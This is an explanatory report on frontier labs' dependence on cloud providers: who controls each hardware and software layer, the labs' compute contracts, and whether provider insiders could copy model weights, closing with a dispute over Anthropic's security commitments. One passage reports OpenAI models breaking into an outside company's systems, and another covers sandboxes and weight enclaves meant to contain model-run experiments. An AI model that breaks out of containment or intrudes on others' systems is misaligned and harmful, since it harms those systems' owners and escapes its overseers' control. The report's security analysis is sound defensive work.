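# How frontier AI labs depend on cloud providers, and what that means for security

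## What does a frontier lab rent, and who controls each layer?

A frontier lab is a company that develops AI models at or near the limit of current capability, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The most valuable thing it makes is its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights and suitable software can run the model. Training a model takes huge numbers of specialised chips working together, and most labs rent these chips from cloud providers, companies that rent out computing capacity they own or operate. The largest general providers, called hyperscalers, include Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, are newer firms that mainly rent out AI chips. A provider's customers are called tenants.

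What a lab rents varies a good deal. At the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. Using satellite images and filings, Epoch estimates the site at 824 megawatts and the equivalent of about a million H100s (an Nvidia chip used as a yardstick). Crusoe, a former crypto mining firm, developed the site and operates it. Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene* lists its power supply as a mix of the Texas grid and on-site gas generation. Control is therefore split among at least three companies. This matters for security because a company that controls a low layer of a machine can usually stop or alter what runs above it, and can often watch it too, unless the hardware has special protection against that.

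### One training job, from code to power

Suppose a lab trains a model on a rented cluster, a large group of servers joined by a fast network. The lab controls the top layer, which contains its training code, its data and the model's weights. The weights change at every step of the run.

The layer below is orchestration software, which decides which server runs each piece of a job and restarts pieces that fail. Kubernetes, an open-source system, is a common choice. McKay reported in *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* that OpenAI's research clusters ran on it in 2024, on top of Microsoft Azure. Orchestration is one part of the control plane, the software and accounts that create, configure and shut down machines and grant access to them. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* contrasts the control plane with the data plane, the physical servers where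 customers' work runs. CoreWeave operates the control plane of its managed Kubernetes service, including the server that receives commands and the scheduler that places jobs. The tenant decides what to run, and which of its people may run it, within limits that CoreWeave sets. Whoever controls this layer can in principle start new software on the machines or lock out the people using them.

Each server needs an operating system and drivers for its chips, and providers differ in who maintains them. CoreWeave maintains the operating system image and the drivers, and lets the tenant choose among published versions. Its servers load a clean image at each boot and keep no operating system between restarts. According to Oracle's *Security Overview*, a tenant that rents a server with no Oracle software on it is responsible for everything from the operating system up.

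The next layer, which some providers omit, is the virtual machine. A hypervisor is a program that divides a physical server into several virtual machines, gives each a share of the memory and processors, and controls which ones get the AI chips. AWS's stripped-down hypervisor has no network software and no way for a person to log in. A large training job uses whole servers, so it has little need to divide them, and CoreWeave uses no hypervisor. According to *ClusterMAX 2.0*, SemiAnalysis' rating of neoclouds, Nebius and Crusoe don't split up their AI servers either, but they keep a virtual machine layer because it makes storage and network isolation easier to manage.

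A bare metal server is a whole physical server rented to one tenant, with no provider-run virtual machine layer (hypervisor) under the tenant's software. Beneath the operating system there is still firmware, the software built into the devices themselves, and in AWS's design the provider controls it. A separate controller inside each AWS server checks the firmware before it lets the main processors start, and a security chip prevents those processors from rewriting it. AWS's *Passive communications design* explains that the same controller can still start, stop or reset the machine over a private connection, even without a hypervisor. Oracle lets its bare metal tenants modify the firmware and reinstalls known-good copies before the next customer gets the server. The next Oracle tenant therefore depends on the reinstallation having worked, while AWS's design should prevent a tenant from ever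 leaving anything behind.

The provider usually owns the chips, and it also repairs them. CoreWeave automatically stops placing new work on a server when its monitoring detects a serious fault, and the tenant must have designed its job to survive that.

Two networks connect all this. A frontend network leads to the internet and to the lab's staff, while a backend network carries only the traffic between servers, which is enormous during training. The provider runs the switches for both. Some of the most important controls now sit in the network card, which in many AI clusters is a small computer with its own processor, memory and operating system. CoreWeave uses these cards for routing and firewalls, and so for tenant isolation (keeping customers on shared equipment apart). A tenant may have full administrator rights over the server but should have no access to the card's internals.

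Storage holds the training data and the checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that the lab saves at intervals so that it doesn't lose the whole run if something fails. A model in training therefore exists in at least two places, in the memory of the chips and on disk. CoreWeave operates the storage systems, and the customer is responsible for the data in them, including backups. CoreWeave also lets customers manage their own encryption keys for one of its storage products.

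The bottom layer is the building and its power supply. The building's operator decides who can physically reach the servers, and an electricity supplier can stop a training run by cutting the power, without any access to the computers.

### Four hosting arrangements

The same stack of layers comes in four main arrangements. The table gives the normal position, and contracts can change it.

| Layer | Managed model service | Virtual machines | Bare metal | Data centre built for or owned by the lab |
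|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and weights | Lab makes the model, provider runs it | Lab | Lab | Lab |
| Orchestration | Provider | Lab, or provider as a managed service | Lab, or provider as a managed service | Lab, or a cloud provider it brings in |
| Operating system | Provider | Lab inside the virtual machine, provider beneath it | Lab, or an image from the provider | Whoever runs the servers |
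| Virtual machine layer | Provider | Provider | None | Whoever runs the servers, if there is one |
| Firmware | Provider | Provider | Mostly provider | Whoever runs the servers |
| Chips | Provider | Provider | Provider | Lab, or a cloud provider |
| Network and storage | Provider | Provider runs the equipment, lab sets its own rules and manages its data | As for virtual machines | Whoever owns the equipment |
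| Building and power | Provider or its landlord | Provider or its landlord | Provider or its landlord | Lab, or a developer or investor |

In a managed model service, the provider runs a finished model and sells access to it. Microsoft says that for such services it secures the infrastructure and the hosting of the model, while the customer, meaning the business using the model, is responsible for its own data, its prompts and how it applies the AI. If an outside lab made the model, the usual two-way description leaves that lab out, even though its weights may be on machines it does not administer.

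With virtual machines, the cloud provider and the customer each control part of the server. Under AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model*, AWS operates everything from the host operating system and virtualization layer down to the physical building, and the customer manages the operating system inside its virtual machine, applications and firewall settings.

Frontier labs that rent from neoclouds mostly choose bare metal. Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026) also report in *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* that the labs generally give the operator only read-only access. This prevents the operator from changing a system, but anyone with that access can still read whatever it covers, which may be enough to compromise a secret.

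The last column mixes very different cases. The largest AI data centre by power on Epoch AI's list, Colossus 2 in Memphis, belongs to SpaceXAI, which develops its own models. The second largest carries both Anthropic's and Amazon's names, but Amazon owns it. In November 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced data centres in Texas and New York with the infrastructure company Fluidstack, custom built for Anthropic's work. Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them* that the investors Macquarie and GIC will own and fund a further set of American data centres, for which Anthropic will pay rent. OpenAI says it supplies its own data centre design in a partnership with the developer SB Energy, which does the building. A data centre "built for" a lab is designed around that lab's needs, but the lab may not own the servers or control access to the building.

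A lab can also lease data centre capacity directly from a developer. Anthropic was in early talks to lease up to a gigawatt from a developer majority-owned by the investment firm Apollo, as part of an effort to rely less on cloud providers, according to The Information's *Anthropic in Talks to Cement Control Over More Data Centers*. Such a lease would remove the cloud provider from the middle layers. The lab would then have to hire people or find another contractor to maintain the firmware, run the switches and replace broken chips. Nanos and colleagues count Google, Meta and SpaceX among the companies that rent chips from neoclouds, even though all three own large data centres.

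Cloud providers call the division of security duties between themselves and their customers "shared responsibility". At AWS, the provider handles security "of" the cloud, meaning the facilities, hardware and underlying software, and the customer handles security "in" the cloud, meaning whatever it installs and configures there. The division varies by service. Crusoe's *Shared Responsibility Model* marks several layers in the middle of the stack as shared. Under all of Microsoft's arrangements, the customer remains responsible for its data, devices, accounts and access rights. A lab can learn from these documents who must patch the firmware, but it needs other evidence to know who could read its weights.

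### The work a lab does on these machines

Labs use rented clusters for at least four kinds of work. Each kind has a different security problem because the weights go to different places and the work needs different amounts of contact with the outside.

During training, the lab spreads the weights across many chips and saves them to storage at every checkpoint. The early phase, in which a model learns from a fixed body of text and other data, does not inherently require a live internet connection, because the lab can bring the data in beforehand. Reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the lab's software rewards success, is less self-contained because many of the tasks involve writing and running code or using other tools. The model's actions run in a sandbox, a restricted computing environment meant to contain their effects. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an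 era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) described frontier reinforcement learning and the internal use of the company's best models as the work it had considered riskiest, because both can combine strong capabilities with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks.

Internal testing means running the model before release to learn what it can do and how it behaves. The lab loads the weights onto chips and gives the model a task, often in a sandbox with tools. Some tests are realistic only if the model can install software or reach something that looks like the internet, so testers always have a reason to loosen the restrictions. After its models broke into an outside company's systems in July 2026, OpenAI paused frontier-model runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, then reviewed the workloads one by one. Its new rules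 call for stronger sandboxes around any model-written code and around ordinary software that a model's output might compromise. OpenAI designed the network controls so that one breached component does not by itself open a path to the internet.

In model-run research, the lab's AI system writes experiments, runs them and reads the results. This requires chips, data and permission to execute code that no person has fully reviewed. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard, offers a way to allow this while keeping tight control of the weights. It sets out requirements for Security Level 5, the highest of five levels that the research organisation RAND defined for protecting model weights. The standard puts everything that needs direct access to the weights, including training and running the model, inside a small "weight enclave" that executes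 only tested and signed code. The model's experiments run elsewhere, on confined machines with few privileges, so its instructions can leave the enclave while the model itself stays inside. Today's rented clusters may not have this division, and without it, code that escapes an experiment's sandbox could end up much closer to the weights.

Unlike a training run, a service for customers has to accept requests from strangers all day. Noor, Rafee and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLMs in Cloud* that a model has to load all its weights from memory to produce each token (a word or fragment of a word). Every group of machines that serves the model independently therefore needs a full copy. When a lab adds capacity in new regions or with new providers, it makes more copies of the weights, its most valuable file.

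### What there is to protect

Besides the weights, a rented cluster holds training code and research results, which would help a competitor build a similar model without the original. These assets need different defences from the weights. Thiergart and colleagues want a physical limit on how fast data can leave the weight enclave, which makes sense for weights because the files are so large. That limit would do much less to protect training code, which is mostly text and small enough to leave quickly even at a restricted rate.

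Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that people and programs use to prove their identity to a system. They may give access to the storage that holds the checkpoints, or to the control plane itself. A lab can cancel a stolen credential within minutes of noticing the theft, although the thief may already have used it. The lab has no comparable way to cancel a stolen copy of the weights.

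Test environments include the tasks, the correct answers and the sandboxes where models attempt the tasks. If the answers leak into a model's training data, its score no longer measures ability. If someone weakens the sandbox, a previously safe test may become unsafe to run.

Security engineers sort the harm that can come to any of these assets under three properties, which are also the objectives of the SL5 draft:

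- **Confidentiality** means that only authorised people and systems can read something. A thief who copies the weights violates it, even though the original is still there and still works.
- **Integrity** means that nothing changes without authorisation or by accident. Noor and colleagues describe silent data corruption, in which faulty hardware produces wrong results without reporting an error, as unavoidable in very large clusters. Malice isn't required.
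- **Availability** means that the lab can use its systems and data when it needs them. A server failure that halts training, with the last checkpoint a day old, costs the lab a day of work on the whole cluster.

One layer can pose very different risks under each heading. A provider's power to reset a bare metal server threatens availability, but a reset alone does not disclose the weights. Someone with read-only access to the storage that holds unencrypted checkpoints can copy the model but cannot use that access to interrupt or alter the training run.

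## Why do labs train and test models on other companies' machines?

Labs let other companies control the lower layers of their machines mainly because renting is the fastest way to get enough chips. Anthropic described a shortage of compute, or computing capacity, in its S-1, the prospectus a company files with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public. The company said it operates in a "compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute", as quoted in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Anthropic orders compute 12 to 18 months before it can use it, and it told investors that it had underestimated its needs in the past.

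Companies that own clouds also run short of computing capacity. In June 2026, Microsoft turned to AWS, a direct competitor, for extra capacity to run GitHub, its code-hosting service, according to *Microsoft forced to turn to AWS to boost GitHub cloud capacity* (Hale, 2026).

A lab that built its own data centers would wait years to use them. In August 2026, OpenAI signed a 20-year lease for a campus in Ohio with a planned 10 gigawatts of power, where one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The first 800 megawatts should arrive in 2028, too late for a model that OpenAI wants to train this year, and construction should run through 2032 (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). The developer also has to build a $33 billion power plant and $4.2 billion of transmission lines. Anthropic likewise said it chose Fluidstack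 to develop its sites in Texas and New York because it expected the firm to deliver gigawatts of power quickly.

Renting also lets labs avoid large up-front costs. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment and $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure, about eighteen times as much. Landlords, chip lessors and cloud providers pay for the buildings and hardware first, and they can borrow to do so because Anthropic has promised to pay them for years. Most of the compute bill seems to go on developing models. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) puts research computing at $9.7 billion and serving customers at $2.4 billion for the same six months. These add up to more than $8.9 billion, so the categories must differ somewhere, but by Kahn's figures research cost about four times as much as serving.

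Some chips are also hard to get except through a cloud provider. Amazon designs AI chips called Trainium, which labs rent from AWS. Google designs its own, called TPUs (tensor processing units), which have recently become available through leases as well as through its cloud. But for years, a lab that wanted an alternative to Nvidia at this scale had to rent from a large cloud provider.

Renting from cloud providers also brings labs customers. Large companies often promise a cloud provider a minimum amount of spending, and Slashdot's *OpenAI Models Are Now On All Three Major US Cloud Platforms* (2026) quotes OpenAI's announcement that Google Cloud customers can count purchases of OpenAI's models towards that minimum, so the money comes out of a budget the customer has already approved. Sales through cloud providers are large enough to distort comparisons between the labs. In October 2026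 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was approaching $50 billion, when investors had been hearing a figure of about $70 billion. Cape Fear Advisors' *Adding It Up* (2026) attributes the gap to a difference in what the labs count as revenue. Anthropic includes sales through cloud partners and OpenAI doesn't, so investors had adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to compare the two.

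### OpenAI: from one cloud to many

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider four years later. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the two companies dropped that exclusivity in January 2025, so OpenAI could rent machines from other providers. However, Microsoft's Azure remained the only cloud platform that could offer OpenAI's API, the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to a model.

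The API restriction lasted a little over a year. On 27 February 2026 OpenAI announced a partnership with Amazon, which was also investing $50 billion in OpenAI. According to Gend's *OpenAI + Microsoft Partnership 2026*, OpenAI and Microsoft confirmed the same day that Azure still had exclusive rights to "stateless" API calls, where the model keeps nothing from one request to the next. The two companies ended that exclusivity as well two months later.

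The terms now in force date from 27 April 2026. OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft published them in identical words:

- Microsoft remains OpenAI's "primary cloud partner", and new products ship first on Azure unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support what they need.
- OpenAI may serve all its products to customers on any cloud.
- Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's intellectual property for models and products through 2032, but others can now get one too.
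- OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap. Microsoft no longer pays a share to OpenAI.

These terms cover sales, licensing and revenue, and include no specific rule about where OpenAI trains its models. The licence gives Microsoft a legal claim on the models as well as a role in running them. Few cloud providers have such a claim on what their customers make. The day after the new agreement, Amazon announced plans to host OpenAI's models, and Google Cloud followed in October.

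Three quarters of the value of OpenAI's signed compute contracts is still with two suppliers, Oracle and Azure, although three years ago it would all have been with one. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) lists contracts at face value, including sums that are only upper limits, and puts OpenAI's total at $730.4 billion. About $300 billion of that is with Oracle for Stargate, OpenAI's data centre programme, and $250 billion is with Azure, a commitment OpenAI made when it restructured in October 2025. CoreWeave and Cerebras, a maker of AI chips, have $42.4 billion between them, which leaves about $138 billion for Amazon.

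OpenAI expects to need more compute. It gave investors a compute spending target of $600 billion in February 2026, and a presentation in July put the figure at $856 billion, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says 856bn* (Stan, 2026). These figures cover all the spending OpenAI expects, whether or not it is under contract, so adding them to the value of its signed contracts could count some spending twice.

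### Anthropic: four big suppliers and a plan for its own sites

Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October 2026, and the amended version sets minimum payments that it owes three hyperscalers whether or not it uses their capacity. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists $121.3 billion for Google, $110.0 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft. The fourth big supplier is SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which also owns the AI developer xAI. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic signed agreements for up to $120.5 billion of SpaceX's compute between May and October 2026.

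The table adds announcement dates from AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* and terms from InterCapital. The capacity of the Google and Broadcom agreement is uncertain. InterCapital gives about 3.5 gigawatts, while Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* gives 5 gigawatts. Broadcom, a chip company, supplies TPUs alongside Google.

| Supplier | Date | Size | Chips | Purpose |
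|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | November 2025, at $30 billion; since raised | At least $44.9 billion | Mainly Nvidia | Extra cloud capacity |
| Google, with Broadcom | April 2026 | At least $121.3 billion to Google; 3.5 to 5 GW under the April agreement | TPUs | Long-term capacity, mostly from 2027 |
| Amazon | April 2026 | At least $110.0 billion; up to 5 GW over ten years | Trainium | Long-term capacity for training and serving |
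| SpaceX | May to October 2026 | Up to $120.5 billion, through 2029 | Nvidia | Capacity at short notice, first used to serve Claude |
| Anthropic Direct (chip lessors and site operators) | From about September 2026 | $125.2 billion in rent over five years | Includes TPUs | Dedicated sites outside the big clouds |

Most of these agreements have no single purpose, because Anthropic wrote its own scheduling software to decide which work runs on which chips at which provider. It told investors that this took "years of significant investment to build". Smaller suppliers come on top. Kahn counts at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, of which $389.9 billion is with the four named here, so roughly $85 billion is left for others such as Nscale and Lambda. (He was working from the October version, before the minimums rose.)

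Published totals for Anthropic's commitments differ mostly because they cover different things. Kahn's $475 billion covers only cloud purchases; chip leases raise it to as much as $750 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the total at roughly $800 billion, which was a fair reading in October. The amendment of 10 November gives $900.9 billion for purchases and leases together, mostly for compute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Half of the new total, $451.2 billion, is future rent on leases that had not started by the end of September. AIStockWire's own figure is $671.5 billion because it lists data centre leases in a separate table. A company that leases a building often resells the capacity as cloud compute, so adding the two could count the same money twice.

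Anthropic has less than a quarter of the money it has promised. Mowshowitz put its cash at $131 billion in October, and its share sale in November raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The rest has to come from customers it may not have yet. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that too little capacity would send customers to competitors, and too much could leave Anthropic unable to pay. He said the company plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects.

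### How much of it is running

Many signed commitments are for machines that nobody has built yet. Of Anthropic's $900.9 billion in commitments, $70.7 billion, or about 8%, falls due in the year to September 2027. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion in total by the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. Sean points out that even the guaranteed minimums become payable only as the providers deliver capacity.

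Some of the total may never turn into machines. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, counts $213.8 billion that depends on a supplier getting its financing, facilities or approvals, or that one side may terminate. Anthropic expects only $4.3 billion of that by September 2027. Until its long-term capacity arrives, the company is using short-term compute that costs more, including $5.0 billion of it in a single quarter. SpaceX also supplies compute in the meantime, under agreements that either side can end on 90 days' notice.

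Gigawatts give a better sense than dollars of how much computing capacity exists. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter piece on Anthropic's building programme, puts the company's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts in 2025, 5 in 2026, 9.5 in 2027 and more than 15 in 2028. The later figures are plans, and delivery dates are hard to trust during a construction boom. Still, the figures suggest that Anthropic ended 2025 with less than a tenth of the capacity it plans to have in 2028.

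A few sites are certainly in use. According to Aesop Academy (2026), Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month under its first SpaceX agreement for Colossus 1, a data centre near Memphis with roughly 300 megawatts of power and an estimated 220,000 GPUs (the type of AI chip Nvidia sells). Soon after the deal was announced in May, Anthropic's compute team was about to start running Claude there for customers, according to a post quoted by Techopedia. The first of Anthropic's own dedicated facilities also opened in 2026. For OpenAI, the Abilene site is running, but the Ohio campus will have no computing capacity until 2028.

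The distinction matters for security because a thief can only steal weights from machines that hold them. The commitments do show where the weights are likely to be in two or three years, and therefore how much time a lab and its providers have to secure those sites.

### Suppliers that are also investors

Many of the companies that rent machines to the labs also own part of those labs. Amazon completed its $50 billion investment in OpenAI by July 2026 and holds a stake of roughly 5%, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*. OpenAI has promised to spend well over $100 billion on Amazon's cloud. In November 2025, Microsoft said it would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia said it would invest up to $10 billion. Anthropic committed to spend $30 billion on Azure in the same announcement. Part of an investment may come as cloud credits, which a lab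 can spend only on the investor's machines.

In what people call circular investment, a supplier invests in a lab, the lab uses the money to rent machines from the supplier, and the supplier reports the contract as future revenue. If the lab's valuation then rises, the supplier also records a gain on its shares in the lab. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* notes that Amazon reported a $12.3 billion increase in one quarter, mainly from its stock in Anthropic. It also found that about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue (the direct cost of providing its products) went to Microsoft.

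Suppliers also provide financing and guarantees. Nvidia is guaranteeing the first 4.25 gigawatts of the Ohio campus, which will be filled with its chips, and would reportedly pay up to $105 billion if OpenAI pulled out and the developer had to sell at a loss. It is also buying a $1.5 billion stake in the developer. Forlini lists potential financing for Anthropic's infrastructure of $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. According to Forkast, separate companies arranged by the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone hold a further $71 billion of debt for chip leases, and Broadcom partly guarantees the chips' future value.

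Critics reasonably worry that this makes demand for AI look bigger than it is. But Anthropic took in $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026, nearly twice its compute bill, so most of the money paying for its current compute comes from outside the circle. Meeting the commitments, however, depends on revenue growing for years.

Cloud providers also depend on the labs. Around 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue comes from OpenAI, according to *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026). On the day the Financial Times reported on OpenAI's revenue, CoreWeave's shares fell 8% and Oracle's fell 6%, although neither company had published any news about OpenAI. A provider that relies this much on one tenant has a strong reason to keep it safe and satisfied, but may also find it hard to refuse its requests, including a risky shortcut to get a cluster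 running sooner.

A lab can rarely choose a provider on security alone, because capital, chips, access to customers and a delivery date tend to come in a single deal. The provider may also be a competitor, as Google, Amazon and Microsoft all are to Anthropic.

### Labs that own their machines

Google, Meta and SpaceX own much of the infrastructure they use. Google is the most complete example, with its own chips, data centres and cloud business. It can fund these from a much older business and by raising money from investors. In June 2026 it was planning to raise $80 billion for its AI build-out, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

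All three still rent from neoclouds. AIStockWire's ledger lists $65.2 billion of signed compute contracts for Meta and $70.9 billion for Microsoft, which also rents compute to both labs. Some of this must be due to timing, since even a company with many data centres can't open a new one until it has power. But Meta rents only about a tenth as much compute as Anthropic, and it would still have somewhere to train models if it lost all of it.

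SpaceX, the parent company of one frontier lab, also sells computing capacity to another, Anthropic, whose model runs in a SpaceX data centre. SpaceX told investors that it has enough capacity to train and run its own models while meeting its obligations to Anthropic, and that it expects to sign more such contracts, according to WIRED's *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $15 Billion a Year*.

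OpenAI and Anthropic are moving a little way towards owning their machines. Under a programme called Anthropic Direct, Anthropic leases chips directly instead of going through a cloud provider, and puts them in dedicated facilities that other firms build and operate. It commits to the building first and chooses the chips closer to their delivery, when it knows which are best. According to the S-1, the strategy is "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator [AI chip] investments".

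The building and its power supply last much longer than the machines. Anthropic leases chips from Broadcom for five years, but some of its power and data centre arrangements run for 20, with no cap on the fuel costs it has to cover. If demand for AI falls, Anthropic can let the chip leases end but will still have to pay for gas under the longer contracts. Landlords may want such long commitments before they build. The Information's *The Attractive Economics Behind Anthropic Data Center Sprint* explains that Anthropic accepts these terms because each server it switches on sooner could be very profitable.

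Similarly, SB Energy will own and operate OpenAI's Ohio campus. Such plans don't involve a hyperscaler, but the lab is still a tenant. Whether such a site could be secured against a determined state depends more on its design than on whether the lab leases it.

### Does using several providers reduce dependence?

Anthropic told investors that its scheduling software reduces its dependence on any single supplier. Its contracts partly support this. No supplier has more than about 31% of the total when the three hyperscalers' minimums are added to SpaceX's maximum. Mixing minimums with a maximum is crude, but the shares would have to change a lot to change this conclusion. OpenAI is more concentrated, with about 41% of its signed contract value at Oracle.

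Losing a third of its contracts would still be a serious setback for a lab. Labs use many providers because none has enough machines, so the remaining suppliers may have no spare ones to replace those lost. With lead times of 12 to 18 months, a lab that lost a major supplier would probably run fewer experiments and turn customers away for a long time. Moving between suppliers is also hard because software tuned for Trainium needs changes before it runs well on TPUs, which is part of why Anthropic spent years on its scheduler.

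Having several suppliers also adds less variety when they supply the same chip. Anthropic gets TPUs through both its agreement with Google and its leases from Broadcom, so a serious flaw in the TPU could affect both at once.

The larger problem is that spreading work across providers weakens confidentiality, even though it improves availability. If a lab uses five providers, an outage at one removes only part of its capacity. But each provider that runs the model has a full copy, so a thief can get the whole model by stealing from any one of them.

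A rough calculation shows that using more providers raises the risk of exposed weights but lowers the risk of losing all computing capacity. Suppose each provider has the same independent chance *p* of a breach in a given year that exposes the weights it holds. With *n* providers, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 2%, a number chosen only for illustration, the lab's risk rises from 2% with one provider to about 9.6% with five. If each provider also has an independent 2% chance of a long outage in a given year, the chance that all of the lab's providers fail that year drops from 2% with one provider to about three in a billion with five.

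Real providers are not independent, since they buy from the same chip makers and run some of the same software. One flaw could hit several of them together, so the second figure is far too optimistic, and a fifth provider adds somewhat less theft risk than the formula suggests. Providers also differ in quality, so adding one well-defended provider could be safer than staying with a single careless one. The direction of the trade-off is still the same as long as each new provider gets a copy of the weights.

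Using more providers creates more credentials as well as more copies. Each provider has its own accounts, keys and support staff, and the lab has to set permissions correctly at each one. Software that places work across all of them presumably needs permission to start jobs at each, which would make it an attractive target, because someone who took it over might reach several clouds. Anthropic's suppliers now also include a site in Norway, with 133 megawatts under a six-year, $10 billion deal, which adds another country's laws and contractors to consider.

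A lab can limit the damage by keeping an unreleased model at one or two well-protected sites and sending only released models to the others. A fifth provider would then add serving capacity without adding a fifth copy of the most sensitive weights. However, this makes scheduling less flexible. Scheduling software saves the most money when it can send any job to any free chip, and keeping the unreleased model off most chips leaves some of them idle during a shortage.

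## Could a cloud provider's staff or executives copy a lab's model?

Every cloud provider that serves a lab's model has a complete copy of it in its data centres. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all run Anthropic's model, Claude, and all three develop models that compete with it. Much of a data centre's security is designed to keep strangers out, so it doesn't protect a lab's model from the provider's own staff or executives.

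Whether a cloud provider's staff or executives could copy a lab's model depends on what kind of access they have. Four kinds matter here, and people often confuse them when discussing the subject.

Permission to use the weights is the most direct kind of access. Someone who has it can load the model onto chips and run it, and perhaps open the files. However, permission to run a model doesn't necessarily come with a practical way to copy it elsewhere. Labs try to limit how many people have permission to use the weights. In plans published in October 2024, Anthropic said it would make access to weights temporary, require another employee's approval, and ask for a hardware security key. A cloud provider that only rents out servers shouldn't need this permission for any of its staff, but one that runs a managed model service needs its own software to load the weights. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's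 models also gives it a legal right to use some of the models it hosts.

On an ordinary server, anyone with administrator access to the host (the machine underneath the tenant's software) can read whatever is in memory, including a model's weights while it is running. A bare metal server has no hypervisor for the provider's staff to log in to, but the provider usually still controls the firmware.

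Technicians who replace broken parts and managers who decide who may enter a data center can physically reach the servers without logging in. Encryption protects the weights on a stolen disk, but a chip without special hardware protection has to hold them in usable form to compute with them. A thief might need more than one server, since a large model can be spread over several.

Even executives without access to these machines can tell employees who have it to copy a model, and can tell those employees' supervisors to ignore it. A rule that two people must approve an action gives much less protection when both report to the person who wants it done.

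### The accusation against Anthropic

In November 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, argued that Anthropic was breaking its security commitments because of where it kept its model weights. He published the argument the day Anthropic announced that Claude would also run on Microsoft's cloud. He had sent Anthropic an earlier version a month or two before.

The commitments were in the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Version 2.2, then in force, required a set of protections called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) for models above a certain level of dangerous capability. Habryka's argument went roughly like this:

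1. The policy covers corporate spies. Under the ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic had to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", and it named corporate espionage teams among those attackers. A team working for Amazon, Google or Microsoft would count.
2. The weights are in those companies' data centres. Habryka inferred this from the long list of cloud regions where customers could use Claude. He took most of the buildings to be ordinary ones, without the precautions of a high-security government cloud.
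3. A senior executive could give such a team almost unlimited physical access. The provider runs the cameras, keeps the entry records and decides which machine gets which job, and Habryka thought it unlikely that Anthropic could check any of this independently.
4. Physical access defeats ordinary protection. A competent team could get the weights out of a running machine without much difficulty.
5. Anthropic was therefore not protected against an attacker it had promised to resist.

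He argued that a policy should mean what it appears to mean, and that a lab's weights are no more secure than its compute providers, but he did not think Anthropic had been especially reckless.

Later evidence supports the second step. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists a group of the company's less capable models as available through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's model services as well as Anthropic's own. Some of these models require ASL-3 protections. A separate version of Claude for national security work runs in AWS's Secret and Top Secret clouds, where every user needs a clearance. So Anthropic uses specially protected facilities for some models, but it also sells Claude through the general commercial platforms.

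The first step is weaker than it looks. The policy had an exception for about ten non-state actors that have state-level resources and are "capable of developing novel attack chains" using previously unknown flaws. Habryka answered that a host would not need such an attack, because it already controls the building. But the exception depends on what an attacker is capable of, regardless of the method it uses, and Google and Microsoft employ some of the best security researchers in the world. He also argued that if these companies qualified, many others would too, bringing the total well above ten. That objection to the number is fair, though three hosts would still fit within it.

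Anthropic left out such powerful actors because it expected tests to confirm that the model would not make them much more able to do harm. This seems plausible for a company that already has its own frontier model. If Google stole Claude, the theft would hugely damage Anthropic's business, but it's less clear that it would make a catastrophe more likely. A second copy, held by a company with no agreed rules for guarding it, would still give others another place to steal the model from.

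Neither of the Anthropic employees who replied to Habryka relied on this exception. They relied on a different one, for insiders.

### Who counts as an insider?

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that Anthropic applies its ASL-3 protections wherever it deploys its models, including in the cloud, and had made no exceptions for any of the partners Habryka named. He declined to discuss particular partnerships, and outsiders cannot check his denial. According to Habryka, Clinton later added that a May 2025 policy change addressed the concern.

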